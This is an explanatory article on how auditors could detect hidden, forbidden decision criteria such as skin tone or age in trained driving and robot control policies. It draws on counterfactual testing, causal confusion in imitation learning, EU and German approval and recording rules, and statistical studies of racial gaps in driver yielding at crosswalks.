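# How auditors can detect hidden decision criteria in automated driving and robot control

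## What would it mean for a control policy to use a hidden criterion?

Automated cars, emergency braking systems and robot arms run on a control policy, a function that maps what a machine senses to what it does next. The input may be camera images, laser or radar returns and the machine's own speed, and the output is a steering angle, a brake command or a short path to follow. Engineers used to write most of this function by hand. They now train large parts of it, and sometimes all of it, on recordings of human behaviour, so nobody has a list of the features that affect braking.

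A forbidden feature is a property of a person or scene, such as a pedestrian's skin tone, that for legal or ethical reasons must not affect a control policy's action. A hidden criterion is a forbidden feature, or a stand-in for one, that changes the policy's action without anyone having declared it. The same problem arises in hiring and lending, but auditors there can read the application file and ask someone for reasons, which they usually cannot do for a braking decision.

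### A car at a crossing

A car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) as someone steps off the kerb. If it brakes hard on a dry road, losing 8 m/s of speed every second, it needs v²/2a = 64/16 = 4 m to stop. If it starts braking 5 m before the person, it stops with 1 m to spare.

If braking begins 0.2 s later, the car covers another 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 m at full speed and starts to brake only 3.4 m from the person. It reaches them at √(64 − 2 × 8 × 3.4) ≈ 3.1 m/s, or 11 km/h. On most approaches the car has room to stop, and the same delay only reduces the clearance by 1.6 m, which few bystanders would notice. A policy that braked 0.2 s later for one group of people could operate for a long time before the difference hurt anyone.

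A crash in January 2026 shows how much a small difference in braking time could matter. A driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who had crossed between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such crashes in the United States, gives the car's speed as 17 mph (7.6 m/s) in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that in Waymo's model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the car and the modeled driver both brake at 8 m/s², the car would only need to start braking about a quarter of a second earlier to account for the full difference in impact speed. Neither account raises any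 question of bias.

### Three designs, and very little time

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the three policy designs an auditor will meet. The oldest is modular. One component detects objects, another predicts where they will move, another plans a path, and engineers specify what passes between them. Investigators can examine records of what was passed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and NTSB investigators found from the car's data that the system had detected her 5.6 s before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her throughout but never correctly predicted her path. The investigators traced part of the failure to the design, which, Fortune (2019) reported, made no allowance for pedestrians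 who cross outside a crosswalk.

An end-to-end policy is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or motor command. It need not produce a list of pedestrians. Some of these networks also output detected objects, but a correct box around a person does not prove that the detection affected the planned path. Hu and colleagues call such models largely "black boxes".

The newest design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model trained on images and text. Hu and colleagues write its action as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input (camera images, the vehicle's state, perhaps an instruction such as "turn left"), F is the vision-language model, and H is an action head that turns F's internal representation into movement. The head may write the action as text, compute it directly as numbers, choose among candidate paths, or refine random noise into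 a path. Some VLAs use one model for everything, while others use a slow language model to guide a separate, faster planner.

Some VLAs also write out reasoning that an auditor could question, but on the road there is seldom time for it. In *AUGUstus*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a driving VLA from Peking University and the carmaker XPeng that runs 12 times a second on a real car. They trained it partly on text that lists nearby road users and where they are heading, but they switch the text off for driving because one 166-token explanation takes about 4.5 s, while the action alone takes less than 0.1 s. If someone requests the text, the model generates it after the action, and the part of the network that computes the action has no access to it.

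Other driving VLAs face the same time constraint. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up Alpamayo 1.5, a ten-billion-parameter reasoning model, and *AutoMoT* (2026) compares several systems. The table below shows how far a vehicle moving at 8 m/s travels during each delay. Not all the teams used the same hardware, so the rows give orders of magnitude and not a ranking.

| Output | Time | Distance at 8 m/s | Source |
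|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMMA, action | 7.7 s | 61 m | *AutoMoT* |
| AUGUstus, written explanation | 4.5 s | 36 m | Ye and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5, action with reasoning | 0.72 s | 5.7 m | Li and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5 after the speed-up | 0.15 s | 1.2 m | Li and colleagues |
| AUGUstus, action only | under 0.1 s | under 0.8 m | Ye and colleagues |
| AutoMoT, fastest mode | 0.04 s | 0.3 m | *AutoMoT* |

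Part of the speed comes from running the slow and fast parts of a policy at different rates. AutoMoT's fastest mode updates its reasoning less often than its actions. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) proposes a similar split, in which a small module computes the path at every tick from a stored reading of the scene. When the car brakes, the language model's state may therefore come from an earlier camera frame. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose models drove a Toyota Corolla. With the fastest model, the car moved a median of about 4 m between the last image the model received and the moment the car accepted its command.

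After the event, an auditor has the sensor recording, the path the car took and, if the company stored them, a large set of unlabelled numbers from inside the policy. The policy did not deliberate, so there is no reasoning to ask about, but the auditor can run it again on a changed input.

### Dependence on a feature

To say what such a re-run would establish, split the scene in two. Let f be the forbidden feature and x everything else: where the person stands, how fast they walk, their coat, the street lamp, the road. The sensors turn the scene into an observation o(x, f), and the policy π returns an action a = π(o(x, f)). The policy depends on f if there is some scene x and some pair of values f and f′ for which

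π(o(x, f)) ≠ π(o(x, f′)).

At the crossing, x stays the same, including the pedestrian's stride and coat, and only the pedestrian's skin tone changes. If the braking point moves from 5 m away to 3.4 m away, the policy depends on skin tone. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a test on the same idea, called "All Else Being Equal", in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*.

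Read literally, the condition is too easy to meet, because almost any change to the image will shift a neural network's output in some decimal place. Braking 2 ms later adds 1.6 cm to the stopping distance, which should not be called discrimination. An auditor has to decide in advance how large a change counts and report how often changes that large occur.

Many policies also choose at random among plausible paths, so two runs on an identical scene can differ. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed objects one at a time from the camera images given to Alpamayo 1 and ranked the objects by how far the planned path moved. Across three random seeds, fewer than 6% of the objects kept the same rank. For a policy like this, an auditor has to compare two distributions of actions, P(a | x, f) and P(a | x, f′), and the difference between them has to exceed the variation between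 repeated runs.

A harder problem is deciding what "everything else" includes. A wheelchair user does not walk, and a child is shorter than an adult. If an auditor changes "disability" but holds the manner of movement fixed, the resulting scene may not exist in reality. If the auditor lets the movement change too, the policy should respond to that change, since a car should allow more time for anyone who crosses slowly. The auditor therefore has to choose which features belong to f and which to x, and the test result holds only for that choice.

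### Late detection, different treatment, proxies

Suppose the policy has two stages, a detector D and a planner P, so that a = P(D(o)). Late braking at the crossing can then have several causes.

D may detect a person late. Suppose it detects one pedestrian at 5 m and another, in the same place and light, at 3.4 m, and P brakes promptly for both. The planner does not distinguish between people, but the action still changes when only f changes, so it depends on f in the full sense. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tests pedestrian detectors for such differences by sex, age and skin tone.

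D may also detect two people on time and return the same result for both, while P brakes later for one of them. Yoldas and colleagues came close to isolating this case in models that read images. They kept only scenes in which the model had answered that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car had to stop for a safe crossing. One model, Qwen-3-VL, still answered yes more often to a separate question about whether the car should stop when it classified the pedestrian as a woman than when it classified the pedestrian as a man. They acknowledge that the scene itself may influence this result, because the women and the men appear in different pictures.

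In a modular system, the log can show whether the system detected a person late or treated that person differently after detection, as it did in the Uber case. An end-to-end network has no agreed point at which detection stops and planning starts, so the distinction becomes a hypothesis about the network's internals. It still matters for the remedy, because better night-time training images may fix a weak detector but do nothing for a planner that gives some people less room.

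A policy can also treat people differently through a proxy, a permitted feature that correlates with a forbidden one and can stand in for it. Clothing is an obvious candidate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warned in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that garments cyclists and roadway workers wear to be seen by drivers may hide them from automatic braking. In night tests summarised in AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, the motoring association AAA found effects ranging from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, depending on the system. Occupation is not usually a forbidden feature, but religion often is, and some religious dress is just as visible to a camera.

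The definition misses proxies. If the coat is part of x, which stays fixed while f changes, a policy that responds only to the coat passes the test, even though it gives people who wear that coat 1.6 m less clearance. The auditor has to think of the possible proxy, run a second comparison in which it changes, and then show from population data who tends to have it.

### How a criterion gets in without an author

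A control policy can acquire a hidden criterion even if no programmer is prejudiced. The simplest cause is unbalanced training data. A detector trained on few examples of wheelchair users will tend to detect them later than other pedestrians. A policy can also acquire a hidden criterion by imitation. Developers train many driving policies to copy human drivers, and if those drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians, as some US field studies have found, the network learns to brake less readily for them too.

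VLAs add a third source, the pretrained model they are built on, which has learned associations from text and images unrelated to driving. Such a model can also bring a personal feature into the decision unprompted. When Yoldas and colleagues had Qwen-3-VL describe 3,346 street scenes, they had to delete 258 mentions of the pedestrian's gender that their prompt had not requested. A system that plans from such descriptions would pass those mentions to its planner.

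The least obvious way for a policy to acquire a hidden criterion is through a failure of imitation itself, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes. The usual method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict an expert's actions from what the expert could observe. In the paper's example, the camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well by watching the light, but it then fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car brakes and cannot prompt the network to start braking. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked learns to brake for pedestrians.

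Earlier driving experiments in the video game GTA V showed the same pattern. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one without them (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove the car in the game, it covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also collided more often on average, though the counts varied widely.

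Later work has found many cases like the dashboard light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies imitators that repeat their previous action. *CIVIL* (2025) gives an example from robot manipulation. If a cup always stands beside a bowl in the demonstrations, the robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls such cases a "standing hazard" of imitation learning, and notes that no fix for one has been shown to work for another.

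The problem in the bowl example could also occur at the crossing. If the wheelchair users in the training drives nearly always had a companion walking beside them, a network could learn to brake for the companion. It would still score very well on held-out recordings, because the companions appear in those too. De Haan and colleagues could notice their failures because the cars drove badly. This failure would go unnoticed until a wheelchair user crossed alone, so a good validation score from the manufacturer is no evidence against it.

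Their analysis also explains why recordings alone cannot show what causes an action. In recorded driving, the causes of an action occur together with mere correlates. To separate them, one has to intervene by switching the brake light on or off, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the expert brakes differently. An auditor can test the policy in the same way by changing the forbidden feature instead of the light.

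### Three claims an auditor might make

The weakest claim is that outcomes differ. Over many approaches, cars under this policy leave one group of pedestrians less clearance than another, or hit that group more often. Supporting this claim requires only records of what happened. It can be true even if the policy ignores the feature that distinguishes the groups, since one group may cross more often at night or on faster roads.

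"The action depends on the feature" is a claim about the policy itself. For example, changing only f might make the car brake 0.2 s later. Testing the claim requires access to the policy, or to a car on a test track, and a convincing way to hold x fixed. Even if the claim is true, outcomes may not visibly differ, because the dependence may arise only in rare scenes, or a delay in one kind of scene may cancel an advantage in another.

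The strongest claim is that a specific internal mechanism produces the dependence. To support it, an auditor identifies something inside the network, such as a pattern of activity that tracks skin tone, and shows that altering that pattern alone changes the braking point. This requires access to the network's internals, which outside auditors seldom have. An auditor who can show only that the action depends on the feature has still found the fault, but cannot yet tell whether retraining removed it or moved it to untested scenes.

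## Which features are forbidden, and what evidence do the rules demand?

Before changing f in the crossing test, an auditor has to know which features the law forbids. Germany and the European Union both ban driverless vehicles from weighing people by personal characteristics. The ban applies to unavoidable crashes, which are much rarer than braking for someone at a crossing.

### The wording of the ban

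The idea of forbidding certain features comes from a German government commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives. For unavoidable accidents, rule 9 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission's rules were only recommendations, but in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) notes that its report paved the way for Germany's 2021 statute. Kirchmair also notes that the report was influenced by the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom a runaway tram should kill.

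That statute added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. The section requires the car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale", in the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). The clause in the bill doesn't list these characteristics, but the Library of Congress' English summary of the enacted law, *Germany* (2021), gives age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples.

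The EU adopted nearly the same wording in its rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Annex II of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) states that, in the event of an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life", the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". This clause doesn't list the characteristics either.

The lack of a list probably helps an auditor, because "personal characteristics", in its ordinary meaning, covers traits that specific lists leave out. Rule 9 names age but not skin colour or religion. Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the general human-rights clause on discrimination, names race, colour, sex and religion but not age or disability. The term may not cover a proxy such as religious dress, because dress is something a person wears rather than a trait.

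"Provide for" is harder to interpret. It fits a rule that an engineer wrote down, but a trained network can weight people without anyone having intended it. The regulation applies the ban to the driving system, which it defines as hardware and software together, so there is a good case that learned behaviour counts. A manufacturer could reply that the phrase covers only design decisions. The Commission's research centre published a guide for manufacturers and approval authorities, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), but its entry for the whole point containing the ban reads "No guidance included in this document as regards this paragraph".

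The ban does not apply to the car at the crossing that brakes 0.2 s later for one group of pedestrians, because that car can stop and does not have to choose between lives.

### When age is a fair reason to slow down

Age is the hardest feature to classify, because good drivers treat children differently. A child on the pavement may run into the road without looking, so a driver who predicts well slows down. Under the EU annex that contains the ban, a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should also take account of the vulnerability of the road users involved. For automated parking, the regulation requires special attention to "children and prams". The Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* presents Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the German commission, as explaining "in which situations technology should not differentiate between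 children and adults", which implies that in other situations it may.

A small model shows why the permitted and the forbidden use of age are hard to tell apart. A car is about to pass someone standing at the kerb, and the policy chooses its speed v by trading progress against expected harm. Let b be the value it places on each extra metre per second, p the probability that the person steps out, k how badly an impact injures this particular person, and w the weight the policy gives to their life. If harm grows with the square of speed, the policy maximises

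b·v − p·k·w·v²,

which gives a speed of

v = b / (2·p·k·w).

Suppose this comes to 8 m/s for an adult with a 1% chance of stepping out. For a child who is twice as likely to step out, the speed halves to 4 m/s. It also halves if the child is no more likely to step out but the policy gives a child's life twice the weight of an adult's. In both cases the car's speed record is the same, and its stopping distance falls from 4 m to 1 m. Only the product of p, k and w affects the speed, so an auditor who just watches the car pass children and adults cannot tell whether it slows for children because it predicts they are more likely to step out or because it gives their lives more weight.

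An auditor has to make p, the probability that the person steps out, equal across the cases, for example by comparing the child with an adult whose movements imply the same 2% risk, such as a jogger heading for the kerb. A policy that only predicts will slow to 4 m/s for both, while one that also doubles the weight on a child's life will slow to 4 m/s for the jogger and 2 m/s for the child. The comparison needs an independent estimate of p, for instance from recordings of how often people in each posture step out, and an error in that estimate would look like a difference in weighting.

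Even with p matched, the gap might come from k, because the same impact can injure a child more severely. Fragility matters less on a fast road, where an impact would kill almost anyone, so a gap that persists there is more likely to come from w. A simpler check uses a child behind a closed school fence, who cannot enter the road. If the car slows anyway, it is responding to age, or to something correlated with age, rather than to the risk.

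The clearest test simulates the situation the ban was written for. A child and an adult are in the road, one on each side, too close for the car to stop, and the car can avoid only one of them. The auditor runs the scene, swaps the two people and runs it again. If the road layout determines the choice, the car goes to the same side both times, but if age determines it, the car hits the adult both times.

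Fragility complicates this test too. A policy that only minimises injury would spare the child because the child's k is higher, and under rule 9 that is a distinction by physical constitution. The EU regulation uses "shall not" for weighting but only "should" for vulnerability, so the ban presumably prevails once a crash is unavoidable. *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, 2018) discusses the philosopher Patrick Lin's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists. If the car only minimised harm, it would hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so penalise the rider who took precautions.

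An end-to-end policy does not have to contain separate quantities p, k and w, so these tests can show only that it behaves as if it valued some lives more. If the car slows for every child it detects but detects children later than adults, the delay can cancel out the extra caution.

### Small differences across a fleet

Liu's main argument gives a reason why a ban limited to unavoidable crashes may miss most of the problem. Human drivers decide separately and have different prejudices, but cars from one manufacturer can all run the same software, which repeats any preference in every vehicle. Nobody has to program the preference, because learning systems with similar goals and constraints may learn the same behaviour even without exchanging data. A fleet that swerves towards an elderly woman every time is allocating risk by age and sex, even though a single driver who did so in a split second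 might have reasons other people would accept.

Liu doubts that discrimination law would recognise this as a wrong, because the manufacturer can defend each decision individually and nobody intended the pattern. In the United States, constitutional claims have failed because discriminatory intent was not proved, even where the unequal effect was clear.

Liu is writing about crash decisions, which engineers expect to become rare. The argument is stronger for yielding, which a city fleet does all day. In an invented example, 3,000 cars each brake for 40 pedestrians a day, and one pedestrian in ten belongs to a group for whom the policy brakes 0.2 s late. The fleet then brakes late about 4.4 million times a year. If the extra 1.6 m travelled before braking causes a collision in one case out of 100,000, the delay causes about 44 collisions a year, none of which involves a choice between two lives.

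Defenders of the crash rule can answer that it was never meant to stand alone. Rule 5 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving calls for cars that drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, so that dilemmas do not arise. The commission also said that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure", much as compulsory vaccination is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will suffer the side effects. A policy that gives one group less clearance does not meet that condition. Defenders can add that banning all distinctions in ordinary driving would do harm, because it would stop cars from slowing down for children.

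The last point is right, and it is a good reason not to extend the ban word for word to all driving. The rest of the reply fits the commission's report better than the law that followed. The German bill and the EU regulation both adopted the ban on weighting in unavoidable crashes, but neither adopted the condition of equal risk reduction, the part that could have applied at the crossing.

### What a manufacturer must show before approval

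In the EU, an authority must approve a type of automated vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer supplies documents, which the authority verifies through spot checks and tests. The documents must list "all input and sensed variables" and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. In a hand-written system, that list would expose a forbidden input. For an end-to-end policy, the manufacturer could truthfully list "front camera", and skin tone would never appear because it is a pattern in the pixels, not a separate input.

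The safety target does not distinguish between groups of people either. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations, and suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. A fleet could meet that limit while one group of pedestrians died at twice the rate of everyone else. A car that copied human drivers exactly, including any racial bias in when they yield to pedestrians, would also meet the Commission's definition of acceptable risk, because its risk would be no higher than theirs.

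The collision-avoidance tests use a "pedestrian target" that stands still, crosses at 5 km/h, walks along the lane or swerves within it. They do not specify the target's skin tone or size, or whether it uses a wheelchair, although Annex II names wheelchair users among the road users the car must detect. The European Transport Safety Council objected that the draft's tests focused mainly on other vehicles and covered pedestrians and cyclists too little. The European Commission (2026) has since amended the annex that contains the tests and added another annex.

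A car can pass the 2022 requirements and still treat people differently. For pedestrians who start to cross, the regulation sets a minimum time to collision, the distance to the person divided by the car's speed, above which the car must avoid hitting them. The published values follow from

v/2β + ρ + τ/2,

where β is an assumed deceleration of 6 m/s², ρ the 0.1 s the car needs to start braking, and τ the 0.3 s it needs to reach full braking. At 8 m/s the threshold is 0.92 s. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs only 0.75 s, so it could react 0.17 s later to one group than to another and still meet the requirement for both. That is most of the 0.2 s delay at the crossing.

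An authority can already test for such a difference under current law. It chooses the test parameters, including the type of target, and it may add scenarios and test any requirement in Annex II. It could therefore run the same crossing with a light-skinned dummy and a dark-skinned one.

In Germany, the manufacturer must make a binding statement that the vehicle meets section 1e, which includes the ban on weighting, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority checks the technical requirements before it issues a permit. The federal government asserted in its notes to the bill, under the heading of sex equality, that the law offers no basis for hidden disadvantage. The bill does not require the manufacturer to compare how the car treats different people.

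### What the car has to record

After a complaint or a crash, the auditor depends on the data the vehicle stored. The EU regulation lists seventeen kinds of event, including the start of an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. Section 1g of the German Act, as worded in the bill, requires the vehicle's keeper to store thirteen kinds of data on certain occasions, including accidents and near-accidents.

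| What an auditor would want to know | EU regulation | German bill |
|---|---|---|
| When the car began to brake | Start of an emergency manoeuvre, accurate to 1 s | Speed and acceleration |
| Whom it braked for | Not listed | Not listed |
| Which software was running | Yes | Yes |
| How it yielded on an ordinary approach | Not listed | Not listed |

The EU event log cannot show a delay of 0.2 s because its timestamps are accurate only to one second. A separate crash recorder stores more data, but only around a crash. German near-accident data could show how hard a car braked, and an auditor could collect many such cases, but could not sort them by who was in the road without images or a list of detected objects. Neither the EU nor the German list of required data includes the moment-by-moment classifications that investigators had after the 2018 Uber crash.

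The United Nations' vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN News report carried by Global Issues, says manufacturers must run audited safety management systems and show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible. They must also monitor and report how the cars perform in service, and fit each car with a system that stores safety-relevant data for oversight. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The report mentions no duty concerning discrimination or personal features, though a short news item might leave one out. Such a duty would fit best within in-service monitoring, since manufacturers will already be collecting the data.

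Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires a statement of safety principles from the government, aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and improving road safety overall. The government called for evidence on those principles in June 2025 and planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. The Act's standard covers how safe the vehicles are, not whether they are equally safe for different groups, so any duty to compare groups would have to come from the principles or from general equality law.

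### Evidence after an injury

An injured person in the EU may be able to obtain more than these records. Directive 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older cars. Under the new directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.

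If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A further presumption, which suits opaque control policies, applies where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

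This could help a pedestrian hit by a car that braked late bring test results and internal logs into court. But the directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and its recitals state that discrimination does not by itself trigger liability. Someone the car merely passed with 1.6 m less clearance has no claim under the directive, and so no right to the evidence.

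## What do differences in outcomes between groups show?

An outcome gap is a difference between groups in how often cars detect, yield to or hit their members. An auditor can measure one from the pavement, without the manufacturer's software or records. Researchers have done this with human drivers, and an auditor could use the same methods on driverless cars.

### Staged crossings in Portland

In autumn 2013, three Black men and three White men took turns trying to cross a one-way street in downtown Portland, Oregon. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) tried to keep everything except race the same. The men were all in their twenties, had similar height and build, and wore the same grey shirt and khaki trousers. On a signal, each man walked to the kerb as the first cars from the previous traffic light passed a mark about 90 m away. He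 faced the traffic and waited until a driver clearly gave way. Two observers, out of the drivers' sight, counted the cars that passed and timed his wait.

Over 88 usable crossings, the Black men waited an average of 9.79 s, 32% longer than the White men's 7.40 s. About two cars passed a Black man before one stopped, compared with one for a White man. The first car stopped in 48.8% of the Black men's crossings and 55.6% of the White men's, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample.

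The design is a physical version of changing the forbidden feature f, here race, while keeping the rest of the scene x fixed. If the matching works, the result supports the claim that drivers' actions depend on race, not only that outcomes differ between groups. The main weakness is the small number of men. If one of the White men happened to look more eager to cross, he would have an advantage in all 15 of his crossings, and an analysis that treats each crossing as independent would attribute that advantage to race.

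In *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017) ran a larger version of the experiment at another Portland street, with men and women crossing in random order. Before the city marked the crossing, the first car stopped in only 9 of 319 attempts, too few to reveal much about any group. After the city painted stripes and put up signs, at least one car stopped in 97% of 409 attempts, and Black pedestrians no longer waited longer than White ones. But the first car stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black ones. Drivers also stopped closer to Black men, going past the stop line, which was about 3 m before the crossing, in 71% of cases, compared with 48% for White men.

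The two experiments found gaps in the same direction but in different outcomes. An auditor should therefore choose the main outcome before the first crossing, because testing four independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, gives a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one false alarm.

### How many encounters are enough

For a yes-or-no outcome such as yielding, the usual formula for the number of encounters needed per group is

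n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two yield rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a gap that does not exist at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. Suppose a car yields to 97% of one group and 95% of another. The auditor then needs 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0475) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,500 encounters per group. Goddard and her colleagues had about 44, and would have needed some 840 to confirm a difference as large as the one they saw in first-car stopping.

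Smaller gaps between groups take many more encounters to detect. Telling a rate of 96% from one of 97% takes about 5,300 encounters per group. Differences in crash rates take far more, because crashes are rare. If a car hits one person in 100,000 encounters in one group and two in the other, the auditor needs about 2.4 million encounters per group, and some of the people in those encounters will be hurt.

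Auditors need far fewer encounters to detect a difference in timing than a difference in a yes-or-no count. Suppose the moment of braking varies between similar approaches with a standard deviation of 0.5 s. To find a delay of 0.2 s, the auditor needs 2 × 7.84 × (0.5/0.2)² ≈ 100 encounters per group, which a team with a roadside camera could collect in days. A yes-or-no count misses the delay whenever the car still stops.

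These figures assume independent encounters, and repeated crossings by the same few people are not independent. Suppose three actors each make 500 of a group's 1,500 crossings, and differences between actors account for 1% of the variation in yielding. The crossings then provide only as much information as 1,500 / (1 + 499 × 0.01) ≈ 250 independent ones. With 50 actors making 30 crossings each, the equivalent is about 1,160. An audit budget is therefore better spent on more actors than on more crossings.

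### What traffic recordings leave open

Recordings of ordinary traffic provide large samples without any actors. The difficulty is confounding, which occurs when the groups differ in something else that also affects the outcome. For a factor that is either present or absent, and whose effect is the same for everyone, the false gap is

(difference in how common the factor is) × (effect of the factor on the outcome).

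Differences in where groups cross can produce a gap in outcomes even when the policy ignores who is crossing. Suppose a policy yields in 98% of encounters on quiet streets and 90% on fast roads. One group has seven-eighths of its encounters on quiet streets and the other has five-eighths. The policy then yields to 97% of the first group and 95% of the second, a gap of 0.25 × 8 = 2 percentage points. This is the same gap as in the sample-size example. If an auditor wrongly attributes it to who was crossing, collecting more recordings would only make the auditor more confident in that explanation.

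Haddad, Podnar and colleagues used more than 1,000 hours of video from two intersections in Austin, Texas, for *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*. Their assistants coded 20,995 crossings by hand, judging each pedestrian's sex, age group and skin tone by eye. The team analysed 2,767 encounters with a car, in which drivers failed to yield to 12.5% of White pedestrians, 16.2% of Brown pedestrians and 16.9% of Black pedestrians.

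Crossing behaviour is an obvious confounder. Drivers failed to yield to 34.8% of pedestrians who crossed against the signal or outside the crosswalk, and to 12.4% of other pedestrians. Black pedestrians broke these rules in 11.5% of all their crossings and White pedestrians in 8.2%. If the same difference held in encounters with cars, it would explain about 0.033 × 22.4 ≈ 0.7 points of the 4.4-point gap. It cannot explain the gap for Brown pedestrians, who broke the rules less often than White pedestrians.

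Time of day also matters, since drivers failed to yield in 15.9% of morning encounters and 9.2% of those around dusk. For this 6.7-point difference alone to produce a 4-point gap, the groups' shares of encounters in the morning rather than at dusk would have to differ by about 60 points. Because several smaller differences could still add up, Haddad and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for factors including sex, age, rule-breaking and morning traffic together. Drivers were still 22% more likely to fail to yield to Black and Brown pedestrians than to White ones, a result that is only just statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

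However, the final model has no term for the intersection. One site is on a university campus and the other is beside a highway, and they have different signs for drivers. If Black and Brown pedestrians made up a larger share of encounters at the site where drivers yield less, differences between the sites could explain some of the remaining 22%.

The effect of clothing is harder to separate from the effect of how a person moves. The assistants also marked people who looked homeless, using signs such as layered or untidy clothes and shopping carts. Drivers failed to yield to 39.7% of them, although the published percentages imply that this was only 23 of 58 people. These signs could affect drivers directly and could also be a proxy for slow or unpredictable movement.

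Whether to adjust for crossing behaviour depends on the auditor's claim. To find out whether a driver responds to race itself, the auditor should compare people who cross in the same way. But Goddard and her colleagues suggest that people whom drivers often ignore may start forcing their way across. If so, adjusting for crossing behaviour removes part of the harm that drivers caused from the measured gap. An auditor who wants to know how outcomes differ should therefore also report the unadjusted gap.

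### What matching and randomising can fix

Matching removes the differences the auditor has thought of, as the identical shirts did in Portland. Randomising the crossing order makes conditions that change over time affect both groups equally on average, even if nobody thought of them. Examples are the angle of the sun and a delivery van that blocks the view for an hour.

Neither method removes differences in how the actors stand or walk. It helps to use many actors per group, or a dummy on a motorised platform that can repeat the same movement with a different skin tone. The policy may respond differently to a dummy than to a person, so the auditor would have to check this first.

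A test that uses identical shirts also cannot show whether clothing, such as religious dress, serves as a proxy for group membership, so that needs a separate comparison. Results apply only to the conditions tested. Both Portland experiments took place during the day in good weather, so they could not have found a difference that appears only at night.

Wolman (2025) reported in *Unyielding Bias* that researchers planned a follow-up study in Texas, in which they hoped to put about 100 people in virtual-reality headsets and observe when they chose to cross. The study could show how crossing behaviour differs between groups, but it would not measure whether drivers yield. The project's leader, Chandra Bhat, also told Wolman that a driverless car trained on the Austin video would yield less to people with darker skin. The language-model tests by Yoldas and colleagues come closer to checking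 this prediction than the video does.

### Staging the test for robotaxis

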